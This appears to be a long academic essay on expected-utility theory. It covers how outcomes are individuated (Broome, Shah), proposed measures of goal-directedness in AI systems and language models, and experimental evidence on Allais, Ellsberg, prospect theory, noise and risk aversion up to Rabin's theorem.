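Redescribing the cake was easy because everyone understands politeness, but the same method also works for people who don't deserve the help. *Weighing Goods* (1991), by John Broome, describes a man called Maurice. He chooses Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses the mountains over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, which violates transitivity. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, which removes the circle.

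Anyone with circular preferences can say the same. If we always accept this reply, transitivity forbids nothing, but if we never accept it, we have to call Maurice irrational for disliking cowardice. Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It may well be rational to mind being a coward, so Maurice's extra outcome counts. If his only reason for distinguishing the outcomes were that the travel agent had listed the trips in a different order, it wouldn't count, and his preferences would be inconsistent.

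The objection is that Broome's rule brings in a substantive standard, because we have to decide which concerns are reasonable before we can tell whether anyone has violated an axiom. The axioms were supposed to leave people free to want anything, as long as their preferences fitted together. Broome saw this and used it to argue against "moderate Humeanism", the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. A moderate Humean must either judge which concerns are reasonable, which means giving up the view, or let people redescribe outcomes freely, which makes every set of preferences coherent.

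Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, thinks that the argument has some force but does not refute moderate Humeanism. Mamou takes decision theory to assume that the description of a decision problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. If so, we only have to ask whether Maurice dislikes cowardice, not whether his dislike is *reasonable*. This suits a person checking their own preferences, who usually knows what they care about. It helps an observer much less, because the observer has to find out what Maurice cares about, mostly from his choices.

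### Replies to Shah

Defenders of the theory can similarly answer Shah by limiting which utility functions count. One way is to fix the outcomes before looking at the behaviour. Suppose a bacterium with limited energy gains from food, and energy matters to it only as a means of getting food. A swimming pattern that uses more energy and finds less food is then a dominated strategy. The theory predicts that bacteria won't swim that way, and this prediction could be wrong. Shah agrees that the theorem becomes more interesting when outcomes are states of the world at a particular time instead of whole histories. But he adds that such states can't capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system's utility function would be restricted to them. For instance, a snapshot of someone's bank balance doesn't show whether they earned or stole the money.

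For people, we often have good independent evidence about what they want. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of the world chess championship. The players want to win and can see the board, so if one gave away a queen for nothing, we'd conclude that the player had blundered, not that the player secretly wanted to lose queens. The lecture notes argue that the theory is no worse off here than many respectable scientific theories, which also can't be tested without background assumptions. This is a good defence when we have those assumptions, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar machine if all we know about it is that it's clever.

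Another reply is to require the utility function to fit what the agent would do in other circumstances. If we guess that the twitching robot wants its arm to move, we can test the guess by tying the arm down. A robot with that goal would try to get free if it could, but ours keeps sending the same signal to its motor, so the guess was wrong. Requiring a fit across circumstances also rules out the crude version of Shah's function, which covers only one history. But Shah defined U for every history, including those in which someone ties down the arm, so U passes all such tests automatically. Testing other circumstances works only if we also refuse to count the agent's own actions as outcomes.

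A further reply is to allow any outcomes but favour simple explanations. To predict the robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest. The second program is much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, even someone with the source code of a strong chess program would predict its moves better by looking for a winning move than by working through the code by hand. On this view, a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected-utility maximiser is the best way to predict it.

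We have to compare the whole goal-based explanation, including the world model and the search for the best action, with the simplest explanation that doesn't mention goals. A simple utility function isn't enough, because "one point per twitch" is about as simple as utility functions get.

This approach has two difficulties. First, "best way of predicting" depends on who is predicting, and many people find it easiest to think of a laptop as wanting things, which doesn't make the laptop an agent. Measuring the length of the shortest program is more objective, but the length depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a long record of complicated behaviour but can easily change the verdict for a short one. Second, some sensible behaviour has a simple rule but a complicated utility function. "Never lie" is a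 short rule, but a utility function over the *results* of speaking that recommended honesty every time would be extremely complicated.

So a defender who relies on simplicity makes the empirical claim that simple goals and beliefs explain the behaviour of capable agents better than simple rules do. This may be true, and people do seem to explain each other this way, especially in unusual situations where habits are no guide. But the representation theorems don't establish it, since they hold just as well for very complicated utility functions.

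### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to make the predictive reply quantitative. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes's theorem to compare a large collection of possible agents, which pursue goals, with a large collection of possible devices, which simply turn inputs into outputs. Each collection gets a prior probability of one half. If the agents give the observed behaviour a probability of 8% and the devices give it 2%, the probability that the system is an agent is 80%. The prior also favours utility functions that a short program can compute, so an elaborate function constructed after the fact to fit the behaviour starts with very little weight.

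MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with n options, it is

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log P(action) − log(1/n)],

where P(action) is the probability that the goal hypothesis gives to the action the system actually takes. The hypothesis makes options with higher expected utility more likely, in proportion to exp(β × expected utility), and β sets how reliably the system picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best. Taking the maximum over β gives the goal hypothesis its best chance, and it lets a clumsy agent count as goal-directed.

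Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is the one that predicts exactly 80%. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

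A version of the twitching robot that always goes left in the corridor reaches the cheese half the time, by luck. Supposing that it wants cheese doesn't improve our predictions, so it scores 0. But if we let utility depend on the movement itself, "it wants to go left" predicts every move.

| Behaviour | Utility depends on getting cheese | Utility depends on the movement and where the cheese is |
|---|---|---|
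| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row is Shah's construction again. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, given a rich enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. They think any such measure has to avoid this result, either by leaving the system's actions out of the outcomes or by penalising complicated utility functions. Leaving out the actions would deal with our robot, but penalising complexity wouldn't be enough by itself, because "go left" is simple.

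A milder form of the problem appeared in one of their experiments, in which an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. The researchers made the task easier by enlarging the region from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the true goal fell, since doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score for that function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal covering only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal it had been optimised for.

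Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy without choosing a goal. The score is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing policies at random. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio, and a policy that the classifier considers 80% likely to have come from a reward function scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 10,000 randomly generated toy environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever. That is encouraging, since we'd expect something without a goal to sit still, but an agent whose goal was to stay where it is would look the same.

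With language models, researchers can set the task themselves. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) first test a model's relevant skills, then compare its performance on a larger task with what those skills would allow. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than chance, and 1 means that it makes full use of its abilities. If random stacking of blocks gives a tower of 10 cm, and a model whose skills would allow 50 cm builds one of 40 cm, it scores 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has. Shah is one of the paper's authors, and the method avoids his objection because the researchers decide in advance that the outcome is the height of the tower. However, the test measures only how fully a model uses its abilities on an assigned task, so a model with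 some other goal of its own might get a low score.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these numbers measures an objective property of the system. They think a score shows how well a model of the system fits it, and the fit depends on how we describe the goal. The mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. We can always add another condition to the goal and get a slightly narrower one that still fits everything the mouse has done so far. If we keep adding conditions, the goal becomes the exact history, which is the kind of goal Shah started with.

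Their argument is convincing against anyone who claims to have found *the* goal of a system from a limited record of its behaviour. It is less convincing against the more modest claim that some descriptions predict better than others, which Rajcic and Søgaard say they can accept. We can also narrow the choice by experiment, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only if the experimenter can observe everything and design new environments freely, and the agent pursues its goal optimally and carries it over perfectly to each new environment. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. It therefore supplements behavioural evidence with evidence about what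 the agent internally believes, since an agent that walks into a wall may be pursuing its goal perfectly well with a bad map.

### Coarse and fine outcomes

A finer description of outcomes makes the theory harder to refute and also makes it less informative. Sen's guest shows how this goes:

| What we include in the outcome | The polite guest | What the theory still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the slice | Inconsistent | Any change of mind between two slices when a third appears |
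| The size, and whether it was the largest | Consistent | Taking medium when the third slice is large, but small when it is huge |
| The slice, the whole plate and the choice itself | Consistent | Nothing |

The middle row is the most useful because it allows for manners but can still rule out a guest whose choices follow no consistent pattern. Unfortunately, we found it by using what we know about manners, and we could not have derived it from any axiom.

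Economists usually describe outcomes fairly coarsely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that social scientists generally take outcomes to specify who owns which material goods, because this lets them derive results such as the law of demand. But the theory then gets some ordinary people wrong. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child, because she wants to be fair. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the coin toss has an expected utility halfway between the two and can't be better than both, so her preference violates the theory.

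Philosophers more often put fairness into the outcome, and the mother then counts as rational. Adding disappointment or avoidable risk to the outcome can likewise reconcile the theory with the choices that Allais put to Savage. But this makes the theory harder to test, and it also breaks von Neumann's method of measuring utility. To measure how much the mother values the outcomes, we would have to offer her a gamble between "Abbie gets the treat, and not by chance" and "Ben gets the treat, and not by chance". That gamble is impossible, since whichever child won would have won by chance. We can't expect her to rank it, so we have to give up completeness or most of the other axioms. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because it replaces the gamble with the proposition "Abbie or Ben gets the treat directly", which can be true. But a preference about such a proposition is much harder to observe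 than a choice between two lotteries.

The choice of outcomes affects the five claims differently. The as-if claim predicts nothing unless we fix the outcomes before we see the choices. The normative claim can use finer-grained outcomes, if the person includes only what they really care about, or what Broome thinks they can rationally care about. Shah's construction is irrelevant to the mechanism claim, because whether a robot contains a utility function depends on its wiring, not on whether we can write one down for it.

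Critics and defenders often describe outcomes at different levels of detail. A critic shows that people violate the axioms when the outcomes are sums of money, and a defender answers that the people also cared about something else. Both can be right, but the defender has protected the theory by giving up the predictions that the critic was testing. The argument that Shah attacked switches between levels of detail. Its claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will look like an expected-utility maximiser is defensible because it lets us describe outcomes as finely as we like. But its conclusion that such a system will be dangerous depends on coarse outcomes, such as how much money, energy or computing power the system ends up with, so someone has to show that the system cares about outcomes of that kind.

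## How well people's choices fit the theory

Most experiments on risky choice treat outcomes only as sums of money. Under this assumption, the claim that people choose as if they maximised expected utility leads to definite predictions. These predictions fail in a few well-known ways, and researchers have reproduced most of the failures many times.

Researchers still disagree about why people's choices depart from the theory. People may have preferences that the theory doesn't allow. They may have preferences that fit the theory but make random errors. Or they may find gambles hard to evaluate and use rough shortcuts.

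### The Allais choices

The gambles that Allais put to Savage are still the standard example. Suppose we draw one of 100 numbered tickets. Before the draw, we choose between gambles A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
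| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Option A is $1 million for sure, and option B is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C is an 11% chance of $1 million, and option D is a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also choose D over C because 10% and 11% feel about the same and $5 million is a lot more money.

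No utility function allows both choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

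which contradicts the earlier result. We assumed nothing about u, so it doesn't help to suppose that the person is cautious, or has little use for money beyond the first million.

If we cover the last column of the table, A looks exactly like C and B looks exactly like D. The last column pays the same whether we choose A or B, and the same whether we choose C or D, so independence requires us to ignore it. People evidently don't, perhaps because that column makes A a certainty.

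Luce (1990), in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, thought that independence was the wrong assumption to blame. We could run the first problem in two stages. We first draw to see whether we have one of tickets 12–100, which pay $1 million whichever gamble we choose. If we don't, we choose between $1 million for sure and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The second problem has the same structure, except that tickets 12–100 pay nothing. Luce pointed out that experimenters had found the Allais pattern only when they described the gambles in a single stage, and that the few experiments with separate stages supported independence. He concluded that people may accept independence but fail to see that the one-stage and two-stage descriptions are equivalent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes both independence and this equivalence, so people who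 violate either one don't choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.

### Ellsberg's urn and preference reversals

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", they bet on black or yellow, which they know covers 60 balls. If they were maximising expected utility, the first choice would mean that they think red more likely than black, and the second would mean the opposite, so no assignment of probabilities fits both.

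The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since within each pair of bets a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet we choose. They don't affect von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which applies to agents who already know the probabilities. The usual explanation is that people dislike not knowing the odds. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) tested another explanation, that people dislike complicated gambles. They offered people a series of lotteries that ranged from a simple risk to something like Ellsberg's urn, and found that disliking complexity has an important effect of its own.

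Preference reversals seem to violate transitivity. Suppose one gamble gives a 90% chance of $10 and another gives a 10% chance of $90, so both are worth $9 on average. Someone chooses the safer gamble, but when we ask what each is worth to her, she says $8 for the safer one and $15 for the riskier one. If those prices are right, her preferences form a circle. She prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, is indifferent between the riskier one and $15, prefers $15 to $8, and is indifferent between $8 and the safer gamble. According to Luce, between a third and a half of subjects in such experiments answer like this.

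The circle of preferences depends on the assumption that a person who prices a gamble at $15 would also be indifferent between the gamble and $15 in a direct choice. Luce reports that later experiments cast considerable doubt on this. People may pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a sum of money. If so, their choices may be transitive, but we can't use stated prices to predict those choices.

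Better evidence against transitivity comes from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used a chain of gambles, each with a slightly different probability of winning from the next. People ignored the small difference between neighbouring gambles and chose the one with the larger prize, but when they compared the two ends of the chain, the difference was too large to ignore and they chose the gamble more likely to win. Others have replicated this result. Luce still considered transitivity accurate enough as a first approximation, but he was much more doubtful that people recognise equivalent gambles.

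### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Tversky proposed the most influential alternative in *Prospect theory: an analysis of decision under risk* (1979). They meant it to describe how people choose, not how people should choose. For a gamble that gives a gain x with probability p and a loss y with probability q, the theory replaces expected utility with

V = w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

The function v measures the value of a change from a reference point, usually what the person has now. Economists had usually applied expected-utility theory to a person's total wealth. The curve for v is steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. For example, if losses count double, an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 is unattractive, because the gain counts as 150 and the loss as 200. The curve also flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between $100 and $200 matters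 more than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200.

The function w replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. The weights needn't add up to 1, and they don't imply that the person has misjudged the odds. Someone can know that a ticket has a 1% chance of winning and still give that chance a weight above 0.01.

One of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known results uses a simpler version of the Allais choices. About 80% of their subjects preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This change should not affect an expected-utility maximiser's preference, because if u(0) = 0, it divides both expected utilities by four. The switch is called the common-ratio effect.

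Prospect theory can reproduce both the preference for a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 and the reversal of that preference when both probabilities are divided by four. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the decision weights w(0.8), w(0.25) and w(0.2) are about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. If we set the value v(3,000) to 1, then v(4,000) is about 1.29. The 80% chance of 4,000 is therefore worth 0.61 × 1.29 = 0.79, which is less than the value of the certain 3,000. After the division, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26 × 1.29 = 0.34, which is more than the 0.29 for the 25% chance of 3,000.

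Because the 1979 formula weighted each probability separately, it could imply that people would choose a plainly worse gamble. The 1992 version avoids this by using an idea from the economist John Quiggin. For gains, an outcome's weight is w applied to the chance of getting at least that amount, minus w applied to the chance of getting more. This weighting also helps explain the Allais choices. On the same estimates, raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to the decision weight, about ten times the 0.009 added by raising it from 10% to 11%.

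### The evidence for prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's evidence came from 20 hypothetical choices. Between 64 and 141 students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States made each choice. These are small samples, and psychologists have since failed to replicate many famous results.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020, *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*) put 17 of the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the sums of money. In the pooled data, 15 of the 16 choices on which the 1979 subjects had shown a clear preference came out the same way. Twelve of the 13 comparisons between choices that Kahneman and Tversky had used to argue against expected utility also replicated. Within individual countries, 81% of the results on single choices replicated, but 77% of the effects were smaller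 than in 1979.

The reflection effect, in which people avoid risks when they stand to gain but seek them when they stand to lose, was the weakest result, replicating in only 73% of the tests across countries. This matters less for expected utility because the axioms allow a utility curve that bends one way for gains and the other way for losses. The common-ratio effect and the other certainty effects, which conflict with the axioms, replicated in every country.

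Ruggeri and colleagues also found that expected utility could explain about 44% of pairs of answers and prospect theory 91%. For comparison, someone answering the common-ratio problem by flipping a coin would fit expected utility half the time and prospect theory three quarters of the time. Of the four possible pairs of answers, expected utility allows two, safe both times or risky both times, and prospect theory also allows the usual switch.

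So 91% is less impressive than it sounds, but 44% is a poor result for expected utility. The 44% can't be used to estimate how often the theory fails in everyday life, because Kahneman and Tversky picked these problems to expose its failures. Most choices aren't like these. For example, nearly everyone prefers a 90% chance of $25 to a 10% chance of $25, as both theories predict.

Individuals also differ widely from the average, so prospect theory describes a group's choices better than any one person's. Ruggeri and colleagues counted how many of each person's 13 answer pairs only prospect theory could explain, and the most common count was five. In an earlier study by Millroth and colleagues, most subjects had poor numerical skills. The most common count there was two, and nobody showed all nine of the patterns tested.

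### Expected utility with random errors

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. Neither expected-utility theory as we have stated it nor prospect theory allows this unless the person is indifferent between the options, so anyone fitting either theory to real data has to add a model of errors.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had 80 people answer 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two occasions. They then fitted expected utility and several rivals to each person's answers, adding random error to each theory. Most of the rivals contain expected utility as a special case, so they always fit at least as well. But for many subjects, the rivals didn't fit better by enough to justify their extra parameters. Expected utility plus noise described those people reasonably well, though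 it described others badly.

Noise can also create patterns that look like violations of the theory. Suppose a person's preferences fit expected utility exactly, with u(0) = 0, u(3,000) = 1 and u(4,000) = 1.2. In the common-ratio problem, the certain 3,000 beats the 80% chance of 4,000 by 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. After we divide the probabilities by four, the 25% chance of 3,000 is still better, but only by 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. Now suppose that the person misjudges the difference by a random amount, so that

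P(choosing the 3,000 option) = 1/(1 + exp(−difference/0.03)).

The person then chooses the 3,000 option 79% of the time in the first problem and 58% of the time in the second. An experimenter would find a common-ratio effect of 21 percentage points, even though the person has no tendency to overvalue certainty.

This kind of error pushes each person's choices towards 50:50 but never past it. It can still change the majority choice in a mixed group if people who mildly prefer the safe option start choosing almost at random while people who strongly prefer the risky one keep choosing it. But each person should give a consistent pair of answers at least half the time, so the 44% average that Ruggeri and colleagues found suggests that noise doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. This evidence is less decisive because the average includes comparisons between gains and losses.

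McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to separate noise from preference by asking people for valuations instead of choices. Each person gave the amount that would make the two options equally good, once for the original problem and once for the scaled-down one. Expected utility predicts the same amount both times. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, averaging the differences should cancel them out but leave any real preference for certainty. The researchers found no systematic preference of this kind, although the same people showed common-ratio effects when they made ordinary choices.

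This is a serious challenge to one of the main pieces of evidence for prospect theory, but it relies on the assumptions that the errors cancel out and that valuations reveal the same preferences as choices. Preference reversals give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

A larger study shows that the amount of noise varies from problem to problem. Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices on thousands of pairs of gambles, with each person answering a given problem five times in a row. They found that models could predict choices better than either expected utility or prospect theory if they let the value of a gamble depend on the alternative. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, reanalysed 948 of the problems, each a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with a similar average payoff. People changed their answers more often when the gamble's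 payoff was more variable, with a correlation of 0.53. If some problems cause more errors than others, we can't add the same amount of noise to every choice, and we need to explain what makes a choice hard.

### Gambles without the risk

Much of the evidence for prospect theory takes the form of a *fourfold pattern*:

| | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | People pay more than the gamble is worth on average | People pay less |
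| Loss | People pay more than the average loss to avoid it | People pay less |

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether this pattern has anything to do with risk. He described a gamble as 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the ordinary version, the participant gets the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the participant gets the average of all 100 boxes, or $22.50 in this example. Valuing a mirror at anything other than this average is a mistake that costs the participant money.

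People valued the mirrors almost exactly as they valued the gambles. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong without risk, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong, even though a sensible answer could never lead to a loss. People who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of the 184 participants in the main experiment showed the patterns for gambles but not for mirrors, which is what we would expect of everyone if the patterns came from attitudes to risk. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

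Participants may have mistaken the mirrors for gambles. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuations of the mirrors were correct, while the median valuations of the gambles followed prospect theory.

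Simonsohn's post on the research-methods blog Data Colada adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. A participant who picks a price near the middle of a list will overvalue the 10% chance, which is worth $2.50, and undervalue the 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. That participant would do this with both mirrors and gambles, so the valuations of the two would also be correlated.

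Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that their error rate fell sharply as they went along. He also shows that the result depends on using medians. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the *average* valuation of mirrors departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, as did about three quarters of the individual mistakes. The correlation between mirrors and gambles also remained.

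Both statistics can mislead here. A minority of careless answers can shift an average, while a median can fail to show a real tendency that affects slightly less than half the group. Among people who answered every question correctly, some made these mistakes even without risk, but most valued the mirrors correctly and still departed from average payoffs when there was risk. That is hard to explain if prospect theory describes only a failure to do arithmetic. Simpler experiments haven't settled the matter. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between gambles, while Simonsohn cites one by George Wu that found large differences.

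Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested more than 4,000 people. In the risky problems, people chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30, and then between the same two options with both probabilities multiplied by 0.2. In the main experiment, they chose the safe option 74% of the time in the first version and 15 percentage points less often in the second, a drop known as the common-ratio effect. People also filled in a table showing what each option could pay and how likely each payment was. The effect was 15 points when they filled in the table correctly and 8 points when they made mistakes. If the effect came from misunderstanding the options, we would expect the opposite.

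Similar patterns appeared in the riskless versions of these problems, but they became much weaker when the researchers made it clear there was no risk. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the similarity came mainly from people mistaking riskless problems for risky ones. They studied the common-ratio effect and caution about small gambles, not the whole fourfold pattern, so they haven't refuted all of Oprea's findings. Their table also missed many of the mistakes people made in the riskless problems, so it could have missed mistakes in the risky ones too.

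They also asked people why they weren't fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, the top-rated reason was that they couldn't be sure what they would get. Bernheim and colleagues took this as a sign that people often lack confidence because of the risk itself, not because they think they chose badly. Enke and Graeber, replying to an earlier draft, asked 206 people a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where people gave this reason as the most important, they also said the uncertainty made it hard to know which option was best. If risk itself makes choices harder, removing it also removes some of the difficulty, so comparing risky and riskless problems can't completely separate the effects of risk from those of difficulty.

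### What the explanations imply

Suppose a woman pays $6 to insure against a 10% chance of losing $25, an average loss of $2.50. A sharply curved utility function could explain this one purchase, although Matthew Rabin showed that such curves imply absurd caution about larger sums. If she also makes the usual Allais choices, no utility function for money fits everything she does.

If these choices express stable preferences, the as-if claim is false of her, at least when outcomes are defined as sums of money. Prospect theory would predict her behaviour better, and an insurance company should use it. The normative claim could still hold, but if she understands the independence axiom and still stands by her choices, its defenders have to explain what is wrong with them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that wanting predictability is not incoherent. Counting her disappointment as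 part of the outcome could reconcile her choices with the theory, but the theory could then no longer predict them from money alone.

If her preferences fit the theory and she made a random error, she might offer only $2 for the same insurance tomorrow. The as-if claim is then false of her individual choices but may be nearly true of her average behaviour. That may be enough for economists who study large numbers of people, as long as they model the errors carefully, because errors don't always cancel out. This explanation doesn't undermine the normative claim, because she chose the wrong option by her own standards and would presumably want to correct the mistake.

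If she found the insurance hard to value and guessed, prospect theory might still be the best way to predict her guesses. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that his paper rejects prospect theory, which he says has always been a descriptive theory. The as-if claim therefore does no better here than it did when we assumed unusual preferences. But we should treat her differently if she was guessing. Oprea argues that governments shouldn't take such patterns as evidence of what people want. If we showed her that the average loss was $2.50 and she then refused to pay $6, we would have no reason to think that she had valued the insurance at $6.

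This last explanation helps the normative claim most, because it treats many apparent counterexamples as mistakes. It works less well for the Allais choices, where the options fit in a small table and a few lines of algebra show the conflict. Savage changed his answer after seeing the conflict, but Allais kept his even though he understood the algebra just as well.

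## Risk aversion and the meaning of the utility curve

The woman who pays $6 to avoid an average loss of $2.50 will, on average, end up with less money than if she had gone without insurance. Her purchase shows only that she doesn't maximise expected *money*. Expected-utility theory lets utility rise with money along any curve, and on some curves insurance is the better choice. Purchases like hers therefore don't prove that nobody maximises expected utility, though people often take them as proof.

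### Expected money and expected utility

Suppose a woman has $10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth, which makes it 100. Someone offers her a bet with equal chances of losing $3,600 and winning $4,000. On average she would gain $200. But losing would leave her with $6,400 and a utility of 80, and winning would leave her with $14,000 and a utility of about 118.3. The expected utility of betting is about 99.2, so she refuses. The prize would have to be $4,400 to make her indifferent, since √14,400 = 120 and the average of 80 and 120 is 100.

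Economists call someone risk averse if she would rather have a gamble's average payoff for certain than the gamble itself. If she maximises expected utility, she is risk averse about money exactly when her utility curve is concave, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. She refuses the gamble in favour of its average payoff because her curve has this shape.

The same curve explains why she buys insurance. If she has a 10% chance of losing $3,600, her expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, which is the utility of having $9,604 for certain. She would therefore pay up to $396 for full cover, although her average loss is only $360.

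### The long run

One popular argument for judging bets by their average payoff is that the actual payoff per bet will be close to that average in the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a bet costing 40p that pays £1 if a coin lands heads. If someone buys it a thousand times, the proportion of heads will almost certainly be close to a half, so they will make a profit of about 10p per toss.

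Expected-utility theory doesn't depend on this argument, which wouldn't cover choices that we face only once, such as whether to have a dangerous operation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof doesn't mention repetition, and in the earlier worked example it didn't matter whether the agent would ever play either lottery twice. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, add that nobody ever has to receive the expected utility. It is used to rank options, and there may be no outcome with that utility.

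The long-run argument also fails for some repeated choices. Suppose an investment has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the stake and otherwise loses everything, so on average it doubles the money. An investor who stakes all she has every year for ten years has about one chance in ten million of avoiding ruin. If she instead receives a fresh £100,000 to invest each year and never reinvests her winnings, a single success gives her £1 million, as much as she would have had by keeping all the money in the bank. Her chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Each investment has the same odds in both cases, but averages are a good guide only in the second, because one year's loss doesn't reduce the next year's stake.

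### Rabin's theorem

Concave utility plausibly explains caution about large sums, but economists have also used it to explain caution about small ones. Many people would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. The woman with the square-root curve would refuse it only if she had less than about $550 in total. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that representing more cautious people by bending the curve more sharply leads to absurd results. If someone with a concave utility curve for wealth rejects the $100/$110 bet at every wealth level, she must also reject an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain *any* sum, even a billion dollars.

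To see why, let one unit be the utility she would lose by losing $100. Since she rejects the bet, winning $110 adds at most one unit. Now suppose she is $110 richer. She still rejects the bet, so a second $110 is worth no more than the $100 just below it. That $100 is the top part of the first $110, and on a concave curve the top part is worth at most 10/11 of the whole. The second $110 therefore adds at most 10/11 of a unit, the third at most (10/11)², and so on. However much she wins, she gains at most

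1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

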